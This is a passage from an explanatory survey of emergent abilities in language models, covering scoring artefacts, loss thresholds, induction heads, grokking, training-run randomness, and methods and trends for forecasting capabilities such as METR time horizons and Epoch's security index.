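An ability can be planned and still appear abruptly in this sense. Researchers have trained small networks only to do modular division, and the ability still appeared suddenly, long after training began. GPT-2's abilities were largely unplanned but improved gradually with model size. Wei and colleagues mention two question-answering tests on which GPT-3 set records without training on the task, but they don't count these abilities as emergent because the scores rose smoothly.

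### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some of the jumps may come from how researchers score the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, point out that many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability to the fifth power:

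| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Raising a model's accuracy per digit from 20% to 50% is a large improvement, but its score on a 100-question test would rise only from about 0 to about 3. The next two improvements are no larger per digit, yet they raise the score to 33 and then 77.

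The same thing happens if the loss follows a scaling law. If the loss on each token is (c/N)^a, where N is the number of parameters and a and c are positive constants, then

chance of getting L tokens right = e^(−L · (c/N)^a)

This formula has no jumps, but when L is large, its result stays close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises steeply.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem even though the answer is a single letter. The model gets full credit if it assigns the highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.30 to 0.49 leaves the score at zero, but a further rise to 0.51 earns full credit.

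To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues had four models from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with size, as others had reported. When the team scored the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct them, scores improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model sometimes got the whole answer right, so its earlier score of zero was partly a result of using too few questions.

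They then looked at the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, though this is a little less striking given that these are two of the most common ways to score a test. The team also found more direct evidence by rescoring tasks on which LaMDA, a family of Google models, had seemed to improve suddenly. The jumps disappeared under a score that used the probabilities the models gave to each option. The team also created jumps deliberately. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the team counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff.

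### What the change of measure leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell even among models whose scores were near chance. They argued that this doesn't explain why the scores jump when they do or predict the model size at which they will jump.

Exact success is also often what people need. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong character may not run. For someone deciding whether to use a model, or whether to worry about it, the change from 3% to 77% is real, even if accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want. They argue that some reported cases of abrupt abilities are products of the measurement, not that language models can never have such abilities. Quanta Magazine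 reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested.

The most useful replies look for jumps under smooth measures, since rescoring can't remove those.

### Abilities that wait for a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Another 28 models, trained on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, showed the same relationship between loss and score.

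On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. The other four were harder: two collections of exam questions, one in each language, and a set of mathematical word problems in both languages. On these, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

The threshold was still there when the team measured the probability that the models gave to the right option. A third measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier, but only because the models became less overconfident. The score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that puts 70% on one of four options at random and 10% on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. A model that puts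 25% on every option scores 0.75, though it is no better at picking the right answer. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Since Schaeffer and colleagues used the same measure on LaMDA, some of the smooth improvement they found could also have come from a drop in overconfidence.

At the threshold, though, scores start to climb gradually rather than jump. The change in slope itself surprises forecasters.

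A loss threshold also explains why an ability can first appear in a large model and later in a small one. For example, if an ability needed a loss of 2.2, the Chinchilla scaling law implies that a model with 10 billion parameters would reach that loss within 100 billion tokens, while one with 1 billion would need far more. A model with 200 million parameters would never reach it, because its size alone keeps its loss above 2.2. If a company trained all three on 100 billion tokens, only the largest would have the ability, and the ability would appear to require 10 billion parameters.

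The 2.2 figure doesn't carry over to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues suggest these four tests have a threshold because they are difficult, but they don't identify what changes inside the model when it crosses the threshold.

### Induction heads

Researchers have found one abrupt change inside language models that they can explain in some detail. These models contain many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when processing the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head finds the earlier "cat" and makes the word that followed it, "sat", more likely to come next.

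This takes two heads in different layers. The first marks each token with the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". The second searches for a token marked as following "cat" and copies it. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never appeared in training.

Induction heads form early and quickly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Researchers measured their effect by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. A model that uses the preceding text well should do better on the later token. The difference was less than 0.15 (in natural-log units) before this period, then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. This change is large enough to show as a bump in the overall loss curve, whereas learning arithmetic would change the overall loss far too little to see.

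In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models got much better at completing the name "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" before.

Several experiments suggest that the heads cause the improvement. Models with only one layer can't form ordinary induction heads, and they improved little. When the team altered the design so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than with the original design. Removing the heads from small models took away much of the benefit. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads form at the same time as the improvement, and the team had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training. A later study of small networks, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), also found that loss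 dropped suddenly as these heads formed.

Induction heads are a good example of something both unplanned and abrupt. Nobody designed them, and the next-token prediction objective doesn't specify copying. They are abrupt in a different sense from Wei's examples, because they form suddenly during the training of a single model. Their final benefit was about the same across many model sizes, so comparing only finished models with two or more layers would show no jump.

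### Grokking and hidden progress

Grokking, the long delay between memorising and generalising, is a more extreme case. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, using small networks that learned tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, in which 12 divided by 5 is 80, because 5 times 80 is 400, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 97. The network trained on half of the table and had to fill in the rest. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it barely improved on the other half until 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly everything right.

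The researchers were training the network to divide, so the ability itself was planned. Its timing was surprising and depended heavily on the amount of data. In a related task with 25–30% of the table available for training, removing another 1% increased the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, the delay largely disappeared.

The accuracy curve suggests that nothing useful happens during the long wait. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues showed otherwise. Once they knew that the finished network added numbers by rotating dials, they could go back through its training and measure how much it was already using them. They divided the main run into three phases, counted in passes through the training data:

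| Passes | What the network is doing | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorising the training sums | Low |
| 1,400–9,400 | Building the dials | Still low |
| 9,400–14,000 | Losing the memorised answers | Rises sharply |

In the second phase, removing the dials' contribution hurt the network's performance on the training sums more and more, so the network was evidently coming to rely on them. This shift was caused by weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, because the dials can do the job with smaller parameters than a memorised table needs. The sharp rise in accuracy came only when the memorised answers faded, after the dials were already in place.

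A progress measure is a quantity that tracks such a mechanism before the behaviour changes. Hidden progress also occurs in tasks other than arithmetic by rotation. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) examines odd-or-even tasks like the ones Michaud and colleagues used, in which a network must find the few positions in a string that decide the answer. The networks seem to make no progress and then suddenly succeed. The analysis shows that training steadily strengthens the right solution while the loss and error rate stay flat, rather than searching at random until it finds the answer.

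This helps explain sudden abilities, but so far mostly after they have appeared. Nanda's team had to know which dials the finished network would use before they could measure them, and they write that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internals, likewise says that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots.

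It isn't clear how much grokking matters for language models. Grokking depends on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in networks that worked with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks that learned arithmetic tables. Weight decay isn't always necessary, since Power's million-step run didn't use it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) calculates for a simplified case how the delay depends on the starting parameters, the amount of data and other factors.

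The small networks in these experiments go through the same examples thousands of times, but a language model in pretraining sees most of its text about once, according to *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025). There is therefore no clear moment when it has memorised everything. To get around this, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tracked which phrases a model had seen in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They found a delay before it generalised on five points of English grammar. The effect is much milder than the million-step wait, but it suggests that something similar can happen in ordinary pretraining.

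### Why the jump comes at different sizes

Most graphs of ability against model size show one model at each size. Training starts from random parameters and takes the text in random order, so a second run at the same size could turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to find out how much this matters.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks did well, others failed, and few fell in between. As the networks got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

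Chance differences between training runs can make a gradual improvement look like a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores 0%, and that the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. A laboratory that trains one model per size might get scores of 0%, 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appears at the fourth size. Another might get 0%, 90%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that it appears at the second. The average over many runs at each size would be 9%, 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%, a steady rise.

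Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that both sides of the earlier dispute are partly wrong. The two groups remained when the team used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the jumps are not just a result of scoring. The size at which one series of models jumps isn't a fixed requirement of the task either. Networks with a single layer never managed the longer sums, so there was a real minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

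The team couldn't afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced part of the last layers with random numbers, and continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, while the larger model's runs all did about as well as guessing or better. Most of the split came from whether a model had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much smaller achievement than knowing the answers. This experiment is weaker evidence about large models than the addition experiment is about small ones.

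In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in real pretraining runs. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. The successful runs learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

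The probability of the right answer stayed tiny and then shot up between one saved snapshot and the next. By then, several attention heads had switched from attending to everything about equally to attending to particular earlier tokens. Two of them worked together as an induction head. The team then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later snapshot into the earlier one, changing nothing else, and this recovered most of the ability. The rest of the network was apparently almost ready before the jump, but lacked heads that attended to the right tokens.

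To see why that step is so abrupt, the team trained small networks on another odd-or-even task, in which three of 16 inputs determined each output. A network that has found only two of the three inputs still performs no better than chance, so the loss barely changes until it finds the third. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right inputs, the networks learned the task almost at once, without the long plateaus.

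The Pythia snapshots were usually 1,000 steps apart, so a rise that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. The main tests also used one prompt each, and a broader skill could improve more gradually as a model mastered different examples at different times. Even so, the results make it risky to draw strong conclusions from the exact size at which a leading model first shows an ability. Repeating such a model's training run many times would be extremely expensive, so outsiders usually have one result per size and can't separate the effect of size from luck.

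## Forecasting a particular ability

Before a large training run, a developer can usually forecast the loss well. The Chinchilla scaling law does this from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Developers often combine the two into C, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, which is roughly 6 × N × D. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the law in this form:

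L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss, and the developer finds the constants a, b and c by fitting the curve to small runs. The constant c is the loss that no amount of computing power can remove. Since b is negative, the other term shrinks as C grows. Suppose c is 1.6, one small run ends with a loss of 2.4, and another with 100 times as much computing power ends with a loss of 2.0. The loss above c has halved from 0.8 to 0.4, so b is about −0.15. After another factor of 100 it should halve again, for a total loss of 1.8.

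OpenAI fitted this law to models trained with thousands of times less computing power than GPT-4. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The forecast was very accurate when tested on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

In Bedau's terms, GPT-4's final loss was at least partly derivable without the full simulation, because far smaller runs were enough to forecast it. The forecast still rested on observation, like his law about gliders, and the training procedure doesn't guarantee that the curve will continue. But on Hovda's scale, the final loss requires far less simulation than the exact value of any one parameter. Abilities vary in how much simulation they require.

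### Why the loss is not enough

Rare skills such as addition barely affect the average loss, so a forecast of that average is almost no help in predicting whether the model will have them.

Models can also reach the same average loss in different ways. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially on tests. Du and colleagues found that models with equal losses got about equal scores, but they trained their main series of models on the same data, so their result may not hold when a developer changes the data or the design.

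According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), scores on some tasks rise steadily as models grow, while scores on others level off or even fall. Forecasting an ability therefore requires some evidence about that ability itself.

### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, the programming test it had written for Codex. It used the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that work, and fitted

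−mean of log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants and the mean covers a group of problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and one with ten times the computing power solves it in 20%. The negative logarithm has fallen by 30%, from 2.30 to 1.61. If it falls by 30% with each further factor of ten, the next three pass rates will be about 32%, 46% and 58%.

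OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Before GPT-4 finished training, it registered forecasts based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

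The method works only if the small models already succeed occasionally. The logarithm of a zero success rate is infinite, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore excluded the hardest problems, where a capability was most likely to appear abruptly.

The same report describes a trend that reversed. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet, given the odds, when the result went against those odds. The task came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models had followed that pattern, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did much better.

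OpenAI published no forecast for the bar exam for American lawyers. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 specifically for the exams it took, so its bar exam score was closer to a by-product of training than its coding score was.

### Common factors across public models

OpenAI's method requires a series of models trained in the same way, which few outsiders have. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used models that others had already trained. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.

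These scores tend to rise and fall together, so a few numbers can summarise them. The team found that one factor, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. A second factor, weighted towards mathematics and code, and a third, mainly for programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within a model family, the general factor rose in proportion to the logarithm of C. Some families reached higher ability than others with the same computing power.

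To forecast another ability, the team fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + v))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three factors, and the w's and v are constants fitted to weaker models. For most tests, the team fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more computing power than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then checked it on 30 stronger ones.

They tested the method on four abilities from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent ones: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The forecasts were much better than those based on computing power alone, and often correctly predicted where performance would rise even when the models used for fitting were only slightly better than chance. For arithmetic, the team had to exclude more of the stronger models from the fit, because so many were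 nearly perfect that the forecast would have been trivial.

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and committed to checking them on later models. By September they had 20 new models, including a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts held up well. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that didn't exist yet.

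In another test, they forecast GPT-4's score on tasks that require a model to act over many steps, using only data from models that scored much lower. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's computing power, so they placed the model on the curve using its actual scores on the standard tests. This method predicts one test result from others for a model that already exists, which could save a lot of expensive testing. Forecasting an ability before the model exists also requires forecasting the three factors, which adds another source of error.

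### Revealing an ability early

Extending a performance curve is much harder when every existing model still scores at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) handles this case by fine-tuning small models on the task. A model that fails with only a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on several thousand. A model must be more capable to succeed with fewer training examples. The paper measures how the required capability changes with the number of examples, then extends the trend to the handful that fit in a prompt.

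They describe a model's score as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score before the ability appears, E is the loss at which it appears, and A is how steeply the score then rises. Fine-tuning raises E, so the ability appears in weaker models. With D training examples, E follows

E(D) = k · (log D)^m + c

where k, m and c are fitted constants. For example, an ability might appear at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 3,000 examples and 2.1 after fine-tuning on 300. If m is 1, the formula implies that a model with five examples in its prompt would need a loss of about 1.9.

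Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They fitted the formula to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked its forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The four tests covered exam questions, mathematical word problems, common sense and grammar. On each, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability appeared.

An error of 0.1 can correspond to a big difference in model size, though many of the errors were much smaller. The team estimates a gap of 0.15 between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a version with about 325 billion parameters.

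They then removed the more advanced snapshots to find out how early they could have made the forecast:

| Test | Furthest successful forecast |
|---|---|
| Exam questions | 4.3 times the computing power |
| Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| Grammar | 2.3 times |
| Common sense | 1.9 times |

OpenAI's coding forecast extended a thousandfold, but it had the easier job of extending scores that were already rising.

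Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. The best Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The team estimated that if Meta trained a larger model on the same data, the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion.

Nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning makes abilities appear earlier. It may bring out something the model has already learned, or speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced. The method also needs training examples and a test, and Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

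### How often forecasts hold

Researchers tend to demonstrate a forecasting method on tests where it works. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a broader 2025 study by Lourie, Hu and Cho, which found that only a minority of scaling laws for test scores extrapolate reliably.

Multiple-choice tests make abilities harder to forecast. Suppose a small model answers a question correctly, giving the right option a probability of 0.20 and the strongest wrong option 0.15. A larger model gives the right option 0.40 but the same wrong option 0.45, so it answers incorrectly even though the right option's probability has doubled. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options, which can't be worked out from the loss on the right answer. Using probabilities as the score doesn't always help. When Snell and colleagues tried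 this on their exam and common-sense questions, the abilities still appeared only after a threshold.

Newer methods make fewer assumptions about the shape of the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network trained on the public training histories of other models. The network forecasts a model's later scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves, and it worked on families of models that were not in its training data. Because it requires scores from the early part of a run, it is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

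*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) forecasts task scores from computing power and the amount of text in the prompt. Its formula, fitted to versions of Llama 2 that accept long prompts, also held for other models across a thousandfold range of computing power.

Post-training complicates forecasting because it can give very different abilities to models trained with about the same amount of computing power. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates an upper boundary, the score that a well post-trained model could reach with a given amount of computing power. This boundary is more useful than the average score to somebody worried about a dangerous ability.

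The same paper cites evidence that test scores appear more predictable when developers have trained their models on the kind of task being tested. If so, planned abilities should be easier to forecast than unplanned ones.

### Trends over time

Outsiders often know little about an upcoming model except roughly when it will be released, so they plot results against release dates. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to attempt it. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or security.

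A model's time horizon doesn't show which tasks it can do. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The trend also depends on where one starts counting. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives three doubling times. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending each trend from there for a year gives very different results:

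| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 35 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours |

The choice of tasks matters too. With METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days.

That same month, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. By March the forecast already looked much too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few long tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that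 public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the times humans took on the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a large systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, but it can't explain the growth from one hour to five during 2025.

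A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work, because a forecast can be accurate on the benchmark and still be badly wrong about real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score most of them, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

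The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. It has also departed from its earlier trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI systems doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

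If METR is right, past trends are a poor guide because one of their causes has changed. The change may also be limited to some subjects. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have deliberately tried to make progress.

### Seven months ahead in security

Epoch AI made a security version of its index to find out how unusual Claude Mythos Preview was. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, and compared the results with the straight-line trend since early 2025. If the line rises by 2 points a month, a model 14 points above it is 7 months ahead of the trend.

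Anthropic gave its partners a version of Mythos Preview in April 2026, about 7 months earlier than expected for a model that good from the earlier trend. The 90% interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was almost certainly ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Since models from two companies were early, the trend itself may have become steeper.

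To make the estimate, Epoch had to judge the highest possible score on some benchmarks, because they contain flaws that no model could exploit in the required way. For ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, it set the maximum at 65%, though any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was only about as good as GPT-5.5, which led some people to think that Anthropic had exaggerated.

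The best models were also already close to the maximum score on many of the older benchmarks. The difference between the two models became clear only on newer benchmarks, including ExploitGym. At the start of the year, nobody could have forecast Mythos Preview's score on ExploitGym by extrapolating from earlier scores on it, because the benchmark had not come out yet.

Epoch did its analysis in June, after Mythos Preview's results were known, so the 7 months measures how far the model departed from a trend rather than the error of a forecast published beforehand. Whatever produced the model's skills, a company that had used the trend to plan its defences would have had about 7 months less to prepare than it expected.

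### Abilities without a test

All of these forecasts require a test of the ability being predicted. OpenAI's researchers wrote HumanEval after noticing that GPT-3 could write programs, so nobody could have predicted that ability by extending a trend in HumanEval scores. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the researchers could not have predicted from each team's reward that seekers would ride on boxes.

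Security skills were different because companies had been testing their models for years to see if they had them. People knew that models might learn to build exploits, but were surprised by how soon one became so good at it. A forecaster can express that kind of mistake in months or percentage points, but can't do this for an ability nobody had thought of, because there is no forecast to compare with the result.

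Without a test for an ability, the closest a developer can come to forecasting it is to use a scaling law for the loss on one kind of text. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, and a developer could do the same for French web pages, chess records or reports of software flaws. If the forecast loss fell unusually fast for one kind of text, the developer would have a reason to look for new abilities related to it. But someone would still have to choose the text and work out what a model might do with a better understanding of it.

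## Whether past surprises make later ones predictable

Nobody planned for GPT-2 to pick up some French, for GPT-3 to write simple programs, or for seekers in a simulated game of hide-and-seek to ride on boxes. The safest conclusion from this history is that future systems will also have unplanned capabilities of some kind. Predicting capabilities in a particular area, such as deceiving people, is bolder, and naming one ability that the next system will have is bolder still. The history might justify expecting more surprises without helping anyone predict what they will be.

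### Why more surprises seem likely

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave two main reasons to expect more surprises. The first is that average performance improves predictably with size but particular abilities do not, much as seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the weather on a given day. Companies know roughly how much improvement they are paying for, so they keep building bigger models, and a bigger model may do things that no smaller one could. For example, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a large set of exam questions where guessing gives 25%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

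The second reason is that people can type anything into a language model, so its developers can test only a tiny part of what it might do. As an example, the team chose a task that they thought nobody should give to a language model: predicting whether criminal defendants, in this case from Florida, will offend again. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program built to make such predictions. The model was also biased. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. Nobody had known that the model could do this until the team tried it, and they concluded that large models probably have many other undiscovered skills.

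The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a more historical argument in January 2022, in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. He listed four times when more data, computing power or training had brought a new kind of result:

| Approximate date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Cheap storage made learning from large datasets practical |
| 2015 | Faster hardware let neural networks overtake simpler methods |
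| 2020 | Language models could do new tasks from a few examples in a prompt |
| 2021 | Researchers discovered grokking |

Since the gaps were getting shorter, Steinhardt expected trends to break more and more often. Four dates are little evidence for this, though. The gaps are 20, 5 and 1 years, and if they had kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many more shifts would have followed within about four months. Steinhardt acknowledged that his list probably had selection bias and gave too much weight to recent events, but he thought a more careful list would support the same conclusion, and he offered to bet on it.

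Only one of the four, learning from examples in a prompt, is clearly an unplanned capability. Cheap storage and fast hardware let researchers use methods they already had in mind, and the networks that grokked were learning tasks people had set them. The list is therefore better evidence that AI will keep changing in unexpected ways than that it will keep developing unplanned capabilities.

New by-products have appeared since 2022, such as Claude Opus 5's skill at finding software flaws, which Anthropic had avoided training. But neither argument included a deadline or a definition of what would count as a surprise, so the prediction could hardly have failed. Developers also now aim for many abilities, which is a reason to expect fewer by-products.

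### Surprises within known bounds

Some surprises are much easier to prepare for than others. Ronald and Sipper distinguish "unsurprising surprise", which stays within well-defined bounds, from "surprising surprise", which takes people completely aback. If a new language model can handle a language its developers never considered, they may not be able to explain how, but they will hardly be shocked, because earlier models did the same with other languages. Claude Mythos Preview's security skills also fell within known bounds, since companies were already testing for them.

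Engineers can learn from past surprises what kinds to expect. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, expect engineers to find a method more predictable as they gain experience with it, perhaps over years. Until then, they recommend extremely rigorous testing. Engineers can use a well-understood theory to judge how far to trust a design, but nobody knows how far to trust a system that has learned its behaviour. Experience also helps most when the method stays the same, and AI companies keep changing their models, data and training.

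### Estimating the chance of something new

There is a simple way to estimate the chance of meeting something new from a record of what has turned up before. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. Suppose a collector has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 30 species appear in the collection exactly once. If N is the number of butterflies and n₁ is the number of species caught exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

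chance that the next butterfly is a new species ≈ n₁ / N = 30 / 1,000 = 3%

This works because the next butterfly caught is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the 1,000 and compared with the other 999. The picked butterfly's species is missing from the other 999 only if the collector caught that species exactly once, and the chance of picking such a butterfly is 30 in 1,000.

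It would be very useful to have such a figure for AI. Someone could list 1,000 occasions on which a model did a task well, count the kinds of task that appear only once, and estimate the chance that its next success will be of a new kind. The trouble starts with the counting, because abilities don't come in natural units. Suppose the list has 30 kinds of task that appear once, and translation appears 100 times, each time between a different pair of languages. The same 1,000 observations can give three very different answers:

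| Way of counting | Kinds seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Translation is one ability | 30 | 3% |
| Each pair of languages is a separate ability | 130 | 13% |
| Translation is one ability, and the 30 rare kinds form 10 groups of three | 0 | 0% |

Biologists disagree about some species too, but nobody would count the same butterflies and get both 0% and 13%.

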